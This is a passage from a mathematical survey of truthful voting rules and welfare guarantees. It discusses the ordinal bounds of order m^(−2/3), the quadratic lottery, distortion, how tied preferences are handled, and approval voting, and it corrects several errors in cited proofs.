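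Picking one of the *m* candidates at random guarantees 1/*m*. The proved guarantee exceeds this only when there are at least 54 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, it is about 0.21%, roughly twice the guarantee from a random pick.

### Lee's rule and a repair

Lee tries to close the gap between *m*^(−3/4) and *m*^(−2/3) with a different mixture. It uses random dictatorship half the time and the top-*k* rule otherwise, where *k* is the cube root of *m*, rounded down. Lee gives its ratio as being of order *m*^(−2/3), and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen cite this result as closing the gap. But the proof contains an error, and the rule's ratio is only of order *m*^(−5/6), lower than the earlier rule's.

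Lee shows that the worst cases need only three types of voter.

- Open supporters value *x* near 1 and rank it among their top *k*.
- Hidden supporters value their top *k* candidates near 1 and also *x*, which they rank just below them.
- Single-minded voters value only their favourite near 1 and rank *x* below their top *k*.

Open supporters give *x* a direct chance of winning, and the proof handles elections in which they make up much of *x*'s support. The mistake concerns elections in which few voters are open supporters, a fraction *s* are hidden supporters, and a large majority are single-minded. The total for *x* is then about *sn*, and Lee finds two contributions to the rule's share.

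1. Random dictatorship usually elects a single-minded voter's favourite. Such a winner has an average total of at least about *n*/*m*, which contributes 1/(2*ms*).
2. The draw from a voter's top *k* picks a hidden supporter with probability *s*. The winner then has an average total of at least about *skn*/*m*, which contributes *sk*/(2*m*), or about *s* × *m*^(−2/3)/2.

In the last line of the proof, Lee puts *m*^(−2/3) in the denominator of the second term instead of the numerator, which makes the term much too large. With this corrected, the sum reaches its minimum of *m*^(−5/6) when *s* is *m*^(−1/6).

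An example confirms that the rule itself falls short. Suppose 10 million voters choose among *x* and a million other candidates, so *k* is 100. One million voters are hidden supporters of *x*. Their top 100 candidates are spread evenly over one half of the field, so each candidate in that half has a total of about 200. The other nine million voters are single-minded and take all their top 100 from the other half. Their favourites are spread evenly over that half, so each candidate there has a total of about 18.

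The total for *x* is about a million, but *x* never wins. The winner's total is 18 with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1, so its average is about 36, or 0.0036% of the best total. In larger elections built the same way, this share is about 4*m*^(−5/6).

Choosing a candidate at random instead of using random dictatorship fixes the rule. In the example, a random candidate's total averages about 110, because half of the candidates have the hidden supporters' votes. The general proof adapts the argument of Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen. Let *w* be the fraction of voters who value *x* near 1, and *t* the average number of candidates that a voter values near 1.

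1. The rule elects a random candidate half the time. That candidate's average total is *tn*/*m*, which contributes *t*/(2*mw*) to the share.
2. If at least half of *x*'s supporters rank it among their top *k*, the other half of the rule contributes at least *w*/(4*k*). Since *t* is at least 1, the two contributions add up to at least 0.7*m*^(−2/3), whatever the value of *w*.
3. Otherwise, more than half of *x*'s supporters value more than *k* candidates near 1. Then *t* is more than *wm*^(1/3)/2, and the random candidate alone contributes at least *m*^(−2/3)/4.

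The repaired rule therefore has a ratio of at least *m*^(−2/3)/4. Since the upper bound is 5*m*^(−2/3), the best ratio a truthful ordinal rule can guarantee is of order *m*^(−2/3), as Lee concluded. The two bounds still differ by a factor of 20. With 1,000 candidates, the repaired rule guarantees a ratio of 0.25%, while the upper bound is 5%.

Drawing from fewer favourites than the cube root misses hidden supporters, while drawing from more gives each favourite a smaller chance. The square root in the rule of Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen is larger than necessary.

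### Truthful rules need not be ordinal

Lee goes further and says it is "impossible to find a better voting scheme" of any kind. The upper bound does not support this, because it covers only ordinal rules and mixtures that include rules using a single random ballot. A truthful rule that combines numerical values from several ballots might do better. Lee also states that every truthful rule is ordinal, but the cited lemma is missing, and the truthful cardinal rules described earlier are counterexamples.

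One of those rules is the quadratic lottery, which Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, designed as a way to learn one person's values without using money. In the published version of their own paper, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen credit Xavier Freixas with presenting it first, in 1984. With three candidates, a person who reports values of 1, *y* and 0 gets

- the favourite with probability (4 − *y*²)/6;
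- the middle candidate with probability (1 + 2*y*)/6;
- the last choice with probability (1 − 2*y* + *y*²)/6.

| Reported middle value | Favourite | Middle candidate | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 33.3% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Suppose the person's true middle value is *v*. Reporting *y* gives an expected value of (4 − *y*² + *v* + 2*vy*)/6, which is (*v* − *y*)²/6 less than an honest report gives. Misreporting the order does not help, because a higher place on the ballot never gives a candidate a lower probability. The lottery is therefore truthful, but it treats two voters with the same ranking differently if their middle values differ.

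Drawing a voter at random and using that voter's quadratic lottery gives a truthful voting rule for any number of voters. Feige and Tennenholtz extend the lottery to more than three candidates by drawing three of them at random, rescaling the reported values and applying the lottery to those three.

### Three candidates

Using numerical values improves the guarantee when there are three candidates. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen obtained the following limits on the best possible ratio in large electorates.

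| Truthful rules allowed | Best ratio is at least | Best ratio is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal rules that read one random ballot | 0.610 | 0.611 |
| All ordinal rules | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| Rules that read one random ballot, with numerical values | 0.660 | 0.75 |

For comparison, a random candidate guarantees 1/3, and random dictatorship and the majority vote between two random candidates each guarantee about 1/2.

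Mixing rules helps because random dictatorship does badly when everyone's second choice is nearly as good as their first, while the top-2 rule does badly when the second choice is nearly worthless. A mixture of 48.9% random dictatorship and 51.1% top 2 achieves the ratio of 0.610. A mixture of 47.6% random dictatorship, 46.7% top 2 and 5.7% majority vote between two random candidates achieves 0.616.

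The quadratic lottery alone guarantees (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, in the limit of large electorates. Using it 71% of the time and random dictatorship otherwise raises the guarantee above 0.660. No truthful ordinal rule for large electorates can guarantee more than 0.641, so a truthful rule that uses numerical values can guarantee more than any that uses only rankings.

The mixture with the quadratic lottery can outperform ordinal rules because it responds to how much voters value each candidate. When half the ballots rank *a*, *b*, *c* and half rank *c*, *b*, *a*, an ordinal rule must elect *b* with the same probability whether voters value it near 0 or near 1. The mixture elects *b* with probability 35.5% if everyone values it near 1 and 11.8% if everyone values it near 0. It achieves about 68% of the maximum welfare in the first case and 88% in the second, both above the ordinal limit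 of 2/3.

The 0.75 limit for rules that use one random ballot comes from a similar election, in which two voters have different favourites but both rank *a* second with a value near 1. A truthful rule of this type that treats candidates alike cannot give a ballot's second choice a higher chance than its first, so *a* wins with probability at most 1/2. Either rival has about half of *a*'s total value, so the rule can guarantee at most 3/4 of the maximum welfare.

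For small electorates, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen computed the best ordinal ratios exactly by solving a game in which one player chooses a mixture of rules and the other chooses a bad election. With values near 0 or 1, each voter has only 12 possible types, because there are six rankings and the middle value can be at either end. The second player therefore has finitely many choices, so linear programming can solve the game.

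| Voters | Best truthful ordinal rule | Best ordinal rule reading one random ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.614 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.618 |

With three or four voters, the majority vote between two random candidates already achieves the best ratio, although it does poorly in large electorates.

With many voters, the full game is too big to solve. For upper bounds, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen restricted the second player to five bad elections with 23,000 voters each. They found these elections and the weights of their mixtures by repeated trial, using the worst elections for one mixture to improve the next. For lower bounds, they used computer algebra to find each mixture's smallest share over all possible proportions of the 12 types.

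### A limit for every truthful rule

No truthful rule, ordinal or cardinal, can guarantee 94% of the best total welfare when there are at least three candidates and three voters. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove this from one voter's incentive to lie, without knowing what all truthful cardinal rules look like.

| Voter | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Value of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
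| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a truthful rule did guarantee 94%.

1. Its expected total here must be at least 0.94 × 2.3 = 2.162. Since no other candidate has more than 2, *a* must win with probability at least 0.54.
2. Voter 1's expected value is then at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 = 0.838.
3. If voter 1 falsely reports a value near 0 for *a*, the reported totals become about 1.6, 2 and 1. The rule must now produce an expected reported total of at least 0.94 × 2 = 1.88.
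4. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the candidates' chances after the lie. Step 3 requires 1.6*A* + 2*B* + *C* to be at least 1.88, and truthfulness requires 0.7*A* + *B* to be at most 0.838. Subtracting gives 0.9*A* + *B* + *C* ≥ 1.042, which is impossible because the three chances add up to 1.

The same steps rule out any guarantee above 40/43 (about 0.93). Adding candidates whom everyone values near 0 extends the bound to elections with more candidates.

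With many candidates, the best guarantee for cardinal rules could therefore lie anywhere from order *m*^(−2/3) to a constant close to 1. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's only stronger upper bound is the one whose proof needs exact ties. They asked whether a cardinal rule that combines several ballots can beat *m*^(−2/3), and the question still appears to be open.

### What rules achieve when they need not be truthful

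Researchers usually use distortion, which is one divided by the welfare ratio, to measure the welfare loss of ranking-based rules. Most of this work assumes honest ballots, and much of it scales each voter's values to add up to 1 instead of to run from 0 to 1. The choice of scale affects how much welfare is lost by requiring a rule to be truthful.

| Scale for each voter's values | Best ratio of truthful ordinal rules | Best ratio of all ordinal rules |
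|---|---|---|
| Lowest 0, highest 1 | Order *m*^(−2/3) | Order *m*^(−1/2) |
| Values add up to 1 | Order (*m* log *m*)^(−1/2) | Order *m*^(−1/2) |

Ebadian and colleagues report both orders for values that add up to 1, and on that scale requiring truthfulness weakens the welfare guarantee only slightly. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in elections with several winners and in participatory budgeting, where voters choose projects to fund. In both settings, the best truthful rules are essentially ordinal and guarantee nearly as much welfare as the best ordinal rules that need not be truthful.

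On the scale from 0 to 1, a rule can achieve a ratio of order *m*^(−1/2) by using stable lotteries, which *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes. A stable lottery draws a committee of *k* candidates such that, for every candidate, on average at most *n*/*k* voters prefer that candidate to the whole committee. Such a lottery exists for every set of ballots. The rule sets *k* to about √*m* and elects a random member of the committee half the time and a random candidate otherwise.

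- If *x*'s total is at least 2*n*/*k*, voters who prefer *x* to the whole committee account for at most half of it on average. Each remaining voter likes some committee member at least as much as *x*. A random member therefore has, on average, at least 1/(2*k*) of *x*'s total.
- If *x*'s total is smaller, a random candidate has at least *k*/(2*m*) of it on average.

Either way, the rule's share is at least about 1/(4√*m*). No ordinal rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose the voters form √*m* equal groups, each group shares its own second choice, and first places are spread evenly over the other candidates. Under any ordinal rule, at least one of the second choices wins with probability at most 1/√*m*. If only that candidate's group values its second choice near 1, the candidate's total is about *n*/√*m*, while no other candidate has much more than *n*/*m*. The rule's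 share is then at most about 2/√*m*.

Requiring truthfulness therefore lowers the welfare that ordinal rules can guarantee by a factor of order *m*^(1/6) on the scale from 0 to 1, but only by about √(log *m*) when values add up to 1. The bad election with 30 candidates helps to explain the difference. When values add up to 1, each of the nine voters who like *x* must divide that 1 among four candidates, so the total for *x* falls from 9 to 2.25. The strongest rival has 1.25, so electing that rival achieves 56% of the best total instead of 22%.

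In the published version of their paper, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen defend the scale from 0 to 1 by arguing that voters should not be "punished" for liking many outcomes. Lee drops the fixed scale and considers *m* voters whose rankings are rotations of one another, only one of whom cares much about the result. Because the rankings don't show which voter that is, an ordinal rule can guarantee no more than about 1/*m*. Lee extends this conclusion to all truthful rules, but the argument works only for ordinal ones.

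The scale also matters for deterministic rules. The plurality winner has at least *n*/*m* first places. If each voter's values run from 0 to 1, every first place is worth 1, so plurality guarantees at least 1/*m* of the best total. If each voter's values add up to 1, a favourite may be worth only 1/*m*, and the guarantee falls to order 1/*m*². According to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), no deterministic ordinal rule has a better order on that scale.

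Other models of preferences allow much better guarantees. In one, voters and candidates are points in a space, and a rule is judged by the total distance from the voters to the winner. *Distortion in Online Voting* reports that the best deterministic rule keeps this total within three times the minimum, and that the best factor for randomized rules lies between 2.1126 and 2.13713. Random dictatorship, which is truthful, has a factor of 3 − 2/*n* with *n* voters, as Anshelevich and colleagues note. Requiring truthfulness in this model therefore worsens the guarantee by at most a modest constant factor, however many candidates there are.

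Ballots can also carry some information about the strength of preferences if voters choose partly at random and are more likely to pick the better candidate when the difference in value is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies this for values between 0 and 1. In large elections, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by head-to-head wins, then come within a factor of two of the best possible distortion. Borda's distortion is unbounded under the usual assumption that ballots follow the values exactly and values add up to 1.

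Relaxing truthfulness slightly can also recover most of the lost welfare. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, construct an approximately truthful cardinal rule with distortion close to 1. They also show that when voters act strategically under a rule that elects the candidate with the highest reported total, the welfare loss at equilibrium can be arbitrarily large, but it is small at the equilibria that voters reach through certain natural sequences of adjustments.

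## Whether banning ties changes the welfare guarantee

Banning ties does not change the share of the best possible welfare that truthful rules, whether ordinal or cardinal, can guarantee, provided that no voter is indifferent among all the candidates. In a single election, though, ties can greatly change the share a rule achieves.

### What the disagreement is about

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen ban ties for convenience and decline to say which setting is right, while Lee presents results that allow ties as more general. Neither paper compares the best guarantees with and without ties.

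Banning ties cannot lower the best welfare guarantee a truthful rule can achieve. A truthful rule that accepts ties stays truthful in elections without them, and its worst case cannot get worse, because those elections are a subset of all the elections the rule covers.

The harder half of the argument is showing that banning ties does not raise the guarantee. When voters can rank candidates as tied, a rule must do well in more elections, and voters have more ways to lie.

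Research on distortion often allows ties in voters' values but not on their ballots, which avoids the question of how a rule should handle a tied ballot. Ebadian and colleagues count a strict ranking as consistent with a voter's values if it never places a candidate above one whom the voter values more. A voter who values *b* and *c* equally may then submit either order, and the worst case covers both. In the opening election, random dictatorship's share approached 2/3 without reaching it. Under this convention it reaches 2/3, because voter 1 can value both *b* and *c* at 0 and still rank *c* above *b*.

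### From tied values to nearly tied values

To compare the two settings, we can replace each tied valuation with strict ones that come ever closer to it. Start with the voter's completion, the ranking that results from breaking their ties by name. Give its candidates evenly spaced values from 1 down to 0. Then mix these values with the voter's true ones, using a small weight ε:

new value = (1 − ε) × true value + ε × evenly spaced value.

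For example, suppose a voter values *a* and *b* at 1 and *c* at 0. The evenly spaced values are 1, 1/2 and 0, so the new values are 1, 1 − ε/2 and 0. The new valuation has no ties, ranks the candidates as the completion does, and still runs from 0 to 1. No value changes by more than ε.

Lee uses a similar step to show that one rule has the same worst case with and without ties, but the step contains a slip. The rule breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered candidate, while the nearby valuations in the proof favour the higher-numbered one. Lee states that the two orders agree and concludes that the rule returns the same lottery in both elections.

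A small election shows why the direction matters. With three candidates, Lee's rule is random dictatorship. Suppose voter 1 values *a* and *b* at 1 and *c* at 0, while voters 2 and 3 value *b* at 1, *c* at 0.5 and *a* at 0. The totals are 1 for *a*, 3 for *b* and 1 for *c*. The rule breaks voter 1's tie in favour of *a*, so *a* wins with probability 1/3 and the rule's share is 7/9. In Lee's nearby elections, voter 1 slightly prefers *b*, so *b* always wins and the share is 1, however small the preference. If voter 1 slightly prefers *a* instead, the share approaches 7/9 as that preference shrinks, as the proof requires.

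Reversing one comparison fixes the step. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014) uses the correct direction in a related problem, where a mechanism assigns items to people. It adds small amounts to tied values "according to the tie-breaking rule", which leaves the mechanism's probabilities unchanged.

### Ordinal rules

The corrected step works for every truthful ordinal rule, not just Lee's. Suppose such a rule guarantees a share *r* when voters have no ties. Breaking ties by candidate name extends the rule to tied ballots and keeps it truthful.

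1. Take any election with ties and replace each voter's valuation with the nearly tied one above.
2. The completed ballots are the same in both elections, so the extended rule returns the same lottery in both.
3. The nearby election has no ties, so the rule's share there is at least *r*.
4. As ε shrinks to 0, every candidate's total approaches its total in the original election. The rule's share therefore approaches its share in the original election, which must also be at least *r*.

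Step 4 works only because the best candidate's total, which it divides by, cannot shrink to 0. Each of the *n* voters values some candidate at 1, so the totals of the *m* candidates add up to at least *n*, and the best total is at least *n*/*m*. Replacing the valuations therefore changes the share by at most 2ε*m*, which is 0.00002 with ten candidates and an ε of one in a million.

The best guarantee of truthful ordinal rules is therefore the same with and without ties. In both settings, it is of order *m*^(−2/3), and the limits of 0.616 and 0.641 hold for three candidates and many voters.

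Breaking ties by name can elect a dominated candidate, but the worst case without ties already allows for losses of this kind. Suppose 50 of 101 voters value *b* at 1 and the other two candidates at 0, while the remaining 51 value *a* and *b* at 1 and *c* at 0. Then *b* dominates *a*, with a total of 101 against 51. Breaking the ties by name puts *a* above *b* on 51 ballots, so a majority vote between the two elects *a*, which gives about half of the best total. If the 51 voters instead valued *a* very slightly more than *b*, *a* would win the same vote without any tie between them, and the share would be almost the same.

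### Rules that use numerical values

A cardinal rule may depend on the exact size of a voter's preference, so breaking ties by name does not determine its outcome. Some cardinal rules need no tie-breaking. The quadratic lottery gives tied candidates equal chances, and its probabilities vary smoothly with the reported value, so it makes no difference which of two nearly tied candidates a voter values slightly more.

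Under other rules, the outcome can jump when a near-tie becomes exact. Extending these rules to ties requires limits. If the extended rule instead replaced every tied valuation with a nearly tied one, using a fixed small ε, and then applied the original rule, it would respond to values slightly different from the voter's own. A voter with a tie could then gain slightly by lying, and that gain disappears only if ε shrinks to 0.

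There appears to be no published proof for voting rules, so the following derivation is new, although its steps are standard. Suppose a truthful cardinal rule guarantees a share *r* without ties.

1. For each tied valuation, fix a sequence of strict valuations that approach it, such as the ones above with ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Leave strict valuations as they are.
2. For every election with ties, this produces a sequence of elections without ties. In the *k*th one, every voter uses the *k*th valuation in their own sequence. Apply the original rule to each.
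3. Choose stages in the sequence at which the resulting lotteries settle down to a limit, using the same stages for every election. Let the extended rule return that limit.
4. At every stage, honesty gives a voter at least as high an expected value as a lie. The honest and false ballots each have their own sequence, and the other voters' ballots are the same in both cases. The inequality therefore still holds in the limit, so the extended rule is truthful.
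5. At every stage, the rule's expected total is at least *r* times the best total. This also holds in the limit, so the extended rule guarantees at least *r* with ties.

Steps 4 and 5 work because both conditions require only that one quantity be at least as large as another, and taking limits preserves such weak inequalities. A strict inequality might become an equality in the limit.

Step 3 needs the most care. A lottery over *m* candidates is a list of *m* probabilities, and every infinite sequence of such lists has a convergent subsequence. But truthfulness compares the results of two elections, so both must use the same subsequence. If the limit for the honest ballot used the even stages and the limit for the false ballot used the odd ones, step 4 would compare lotteries that the original rule never offered under the same circumstances.

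For finitely many elections, we can find suitable stages by choosing a subsequence for the first election, then a subsequence of that one for the second, and so on. This method is not enough for numerical valuations, which produce uncountably many elections. Tychonoff's theorem, a standard result in topology, implies that a generalised kind of subsequence exists along which the lotteries converge in every election at once. This shows that the extended rule exists but gives no formula for computing it.

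*On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (Babaioff and Frosh, 2026) applies the same method to the related problem of dividing goods among people without using money. A person's maximin share is the most they could secure by splitting the goods into one bundle per person and taking the least valuable bundle. Babaioff and Frosh prove that, with at least three people, no truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than 9/10 of this share.

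Their basic proof uses people who value some goods equally. To extend it to strict rankings, they suppose for contradiction that truthful mechanisms with a guarantee above 9/10 exist for strict valuations ever closer to the tied ones. Each person in the proof has only two possible valuations, so there are finitely many cases, and some subsequence of the mechanisms converges in all of them. The limit would be a truthful mechanism that beats 9/10 with ties, which they have already ruled out. They note that the argument does not require the mechanisms to be continuous.

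*Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) takes limits of mechanisms that assign tasks to machines. It considers only rational-valued inputs. There are countably many, so a diagonal argument can pick one sequence of mechanisms that converges on every one of them.

Banning ties in voting cannot raise the best welfare guarantee of truthful cardinal rules either, so any upper bound on that guarantee proved with ties allowed also holds without them.

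### A bound proved only with ties

This conclusion resolves a problem that Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen left open. They proved that when ties are allowed, no truthful rule, ordinal or cardinal, can guarantee more than order log log *m* / log *m* of the best total. They mention "interesting technical difficulties" in adapting the proof to strict valuations.

The proof treats the assignment of items as an election. Each way of assigning the items is a candidate, and a voter values it by the item they would receive. Ties are unavoidable because different assignments can give a voter the same item, as with the flatmates' rooms. A truthful voting rule would also serve as a truthful mechanism for assigning items, with the same welfare guarantee, so any limit on the welfare such mechanisms can guarantee applies to truthful voting rules too.

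Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that when *n* items are assigned to *n* people, no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than order 1/√*n* of the best total. To illustrate their argument, suppose a car and 100 paintings are available to 10,000 people, each of whom can receive at most one item.

- Each of 100 collectors has a different favourite painting, which they value at 1. They value the car and the other paintings at 0.02.
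- The other 9,900 people value the car at 1 and every painting at 0.02.

Everyone values receiving nothing at 0. The best assignment gives every collector their favourite painting and someone else the car, for a total of 101.

1. We can assume that the mechanism treats people alike, since relabelling them at random does not lower its guarantee.
2. Suppose one of the collectors were actually an ordinary person. There would then be 9,901 people with identical values. The car and the paintings are worth at most 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3 to them in total, so each has an expected value of at most 3/9,901, or about 0.0003.
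3. This person could pretend to be the collector and would then receive the collector's favourite painting as often as a real collector does. The painting is worth 0.02 to an ordinary person. For the lie not to pay, a collector's chance of getting their favourite painting must be at most 0.0003/0.02, or about 1.5%.
4. In the original problem, each painting therefore contributes at most about 0.015 + 0.02 to the expected total. The 100 paintings contribute about 3.5 and the car at most 1.

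So the mechanism's expected total is at most about 4.5 out of 101, or 4.5%. The argument works for cardinal mechanisms because it does not depend on how the mechanism uses the reported values. Any mechanism that reliably gave collectors their favourites would give ordinary people a reason to pose as collectors.

If each possible assignment is treated as a candidate in an election, this problem has about 10^404 candidates. In general, there are roughly *n*^√*n* ways to assign about √*n* valuable items to *n* people. If *m* is the number of candidates, then √*n* is of order log *m* / log log *m*, which gives the bound.

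The theorem as printed requires *m* to be at least *n*^(⌊√*n*⌋ + 2), where ⌊√*n*⌋ is √*n* rounded down. This would allow the number of candidates, *m*, to grow without limit while the number of voters, *n*, stays fixed. That cannot be right, because with two voters, random dictatorship achieves at least half of the best total however many candidates there are. The winner is always worth 1 to at least one voter, and no candidate is worth more than 2 in total. The proof requires enough voters for the given number of candidates. Copying every voter the same number of times then extends the bound to larger electorates.

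Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen do not explain what made the proof hard to adapt, but one likely obstacle is the loss of symmetry. Step 2 relies on thousands of interchangeable people with identical values. If voters had to rank all the assignments strictly, each would have to rank one assignment above another even when the only difference is that two other people have swapped paintings, so the ballots would no longer be symmetric.

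The limit argument avoids this obstacle and shows that the bound also holds for strict valuations. If a truthful rule beat the bound without ties, its extension would beat it with ties, which the theorem rules out. The proof uses only finitely many elections, so an ordinary subsequence is enough.

For cardinal rules, the best guarantee with many candidates is now known to lie between order *m*^(−2/3) and order log log *m* / log *m*, whether or not voters may have ties. The gap is still wide, because log log *m* / log *m* shrinks more slowly than any negative power of *m*. With 10^404 candidates, *m*^(−2/3) is about 10^(−269), compared with the 4.5% in the example.

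### How ties change the result of a single election

Ties can affect welfare even when the guarantees are equal. Suppose ten voters choose among 11 candidates. Each voter values two candidates at 1, *x* and one whom no other voter values, and the rest at 0. The total value is 10 for *x* and 1 for each of the others.

The table shows the share of the best total that random dictatorship achieves with different ways of choosing among the drawn voter's two favourites.

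| Who or what breaks the tie | Share with exact ties | Share if voters slightly prefer their own candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Name order with *x* first | 1 | About 0.1 |
| Name order with *x* last | 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Fair draw | 0.55 | About 0.1 |
| Further voters, in random order | 1 | About 0.1 |

Later voters always choose *x*, because the second voter in the order values *x* at 1 and the first voter's own candidate at 0. Random serial dictatorship therefore achieves the highest possible welfare in this election, whatever the candidates' names.

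This advantage disappears as soon as each voter has the slightest preference for their own candidate. Every voter then has a single favourite, so all the methods give the same result and *x* never wins. Random serial dictatorship's share falls from 1 to about 0.1, even though the voters' values have hardly changed.

The example illustrates a general fact that follows from the definitions. A truthful rule that accepts ties, ordinal or cardinal, has the same welfare ratio whether or not its worst case includes elections with ties. The proof starts with any election that has ties.

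1. Change voter 1's valuation slightly by subtracting from each candidate's value a tiny multiple ε of that candidate's total. Then rescale the valuation so that it runs from 0 to 1. This breaks voter 1's ties in favour of candidates with lower totals. If two tied candidates also have equal totals, an even smaller change can separate them.
2. Call the lottery before the change *p* and the lottery after it *q*. With the old valuation, voter 1 must find *p* at least as good as *q*, or the rule would not be truthful. With the new valuation, voter 1 must find *q* at least as good as *p*.
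3. Apart from the rescaling, which does not affect how a voter compares lotteries, the two valuations differ only by ε times the candidates' totals. Both comparisons can therefore hold only if the expected total of *q* is no higher than that of *p*.
4. Change the other voters' valuations in the same way, one at a time. The result is an election without ties in which the values are almost the same as before and the expected total is no higher, apart from differences that vanish as ε shrinks.

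The rule's share in the original election is therefore at least its guarantee without ties. In the example, *x* has the highest total, so step 1 makes each voter slightly prefer their own candidate, which lowers the share to about 0.1.

All truthful ways of extending random dictatorship to tied ballots therefore have the same welfare ratio. The ratio can't be used to choose among them, even though some produce much better results when exact ties are common.

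### Voters who are indifferent among all candidates

The scale from 0 to 1 leaves out voters who are indifferent among all the candidates. With only two candidates, this excludes every tie.

To include indifferent voters, we would have to decide how to count their indifference, and that choice can change the results. Suppose one voter prefers *b* to *a* and the other 99 are indifferent. If ties on individual ballots are broken by candidate name, majority vote elects *a*.

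- If the indifferent voters value both candidates at 0, *a* has a total of 0 and *b* has a total of 1, so the rule's share is 0.
- If they value both candidates at 1, *a* has a total of 99 and *b* has a total of 100, so the share is 0.99.

The argument for ordinal rules fails under the first convention because no sequence of scaled valuations approaches complete indifference. A voter who barely prefers *b* to *a* values them at 1 and 0 after scaling, just as a voter with a strong preference does. Majority vote between two candidates therefore has a welfare ratio of 1 when everyone has a preference. If all the voters were completely indifferent, the best total would also be 0, and the share would be undefined.

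A rule can often avoid this loss by ignoring completely indifferent voters. In the example, majority vote among the voters with a preference elects *b*. The rule with a ratio of order *m*^(−2/3) also keeps its guarantee under the first convention if it draws only voters who have a preference. Nobody gains by falsely claiming to be completely indifferent, because when the rule draws an honest voter, it gives each of that voter's top *k* candidates a chance of 1/*k*, and no other voter's ballot would give any candidate a higher chance.

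For assignments, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues consider a scale on which everyone's highest value is 1 but the lowest may be above 0, which allows for people who are nearly or completely indifferent among all the items. They show that letting people choose items in random order still guarantees a share of order 1/√*n*.

### Equal distances

Some voting models treat voters and candidates as points in a space and look for a rule that keeps the total distance from voters to the winner low. These models usually allow equal distances but not tied ballots. Voters rank nearer candidates above farther ones and may rank two equally distant candidates in either order, as in *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026). The same distances can therefore produce different ballots, but none of the results in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) depend on how voters break such ties.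 *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) allows equal distances only to avoid working with infinitesimal ones, and notes that similar results hold when equal distances are not allowed.

The welfare ratio needs separate treatment when the best total distance is zero, which happens if every voter is at the same point as some candidate. Suppose all voters are at one point, *a* is at distance ε from it and *b* is at distance 2ε. Electing *b* gives twice the total distance of electing *a* for every ε > 0, but when ε = 0 both totals are zero and the ratio becomes 0/0. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, counts 0/0 as 1 and any positive total divided by 0 as infinite. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) avoids division by defining a rule's factor as the smallest number α for which the rule's expected total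 distance is never more than α times that of any candidate. Because this inequality is weak, it still holds in the limit as the best total goes to zero.

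## When every voter only approves or disapproves

Some voters divide the candidates into acceptable and unacceptable, and are indifferent within each class. With three or more candidates, every such voter has at least one tie. If all voters are like this, approval voting is truthful and always elects a candidate with the highest total value, so its welfare ratio is 1. However, it can leave a large minority with nothing, and no efficient and truthful rule can avoid this in every election.

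### Why approval voting is truthful

Under approval voting, each voter votes for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Ties for first place are broken by candidate name. An honest voter who sorts the candidates into two classes votes for everyone in the upper class and nobody in the lower one.

Suppose *y* wins when a voter is honest. If the voter approves of *y*, they can't get a better result by lying. Otherwise, let *x* be any candidate the voter approves of.

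1. With the honest ballot, *y* has more votes than *x*, or equally many and an earlier place in the name order.
2. The honest ballot already gives *x* a vote and *y* none. A false ballot can therefore only lower *x*'s count or raise *y*'s.
3. So *y* still finishes ahead of *x*. This holds for every *x* the voter approves of, so the lie cannot elect any of them.

*The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences* (Li, Plaxton and Sinha, 2021) extends the proof to groups and shows that no group can lie in a way that benefits every member. As with majority vote between two candidates, indifferent members can still lie to help the rest of their group without making themselves worse off.

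None of this contradicts the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, whose proof relies on strict rankings. With three or more candidates, a voter who only approves or disapproves must be indifferent between at least two of them, and so cannot have a strict ranking.

Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, compared approval voting with every other system in which voters mark candidates without ranking them and the candidate with the most votes wins. These systems differ in how many candidates a ballot may name. A ballot is sensible if no other ballot never does worse and sometimes does better. Only approval voting always gives exactly one sensible ballot to a voter who divides the candidates into two classes and is indifferent within each. Under plurality, for example, a voter who likes *a*, *b* and *c* equally and dislikes *d* has three sensible ballots, and has to guess which of the three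 candidates has the best chance.

Brams and Fishburn also proved that, when every voter sorts the candidates into two classes, the approval winner never loses a head-to-head vote. Voters who approve both candidates or neither don't affect such a vote, so the margin equals the difference between the two approval totals. Approval voting is therefore a truthful Condorcet rule on these preferences. Brandt's proof that no such rule exists for weak rankings in general depends on voters with three levels of preference.

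According to Vorsatz's *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, approval voting is the only rule in this setting that is anonymous, neutral, truthful and strictly monotone. Strict monotonicity roughly means that one extra vote breaks a tie. Brandl and Peters give eight characterisations of approval voting in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*.

### Why it achieves the highest welfare

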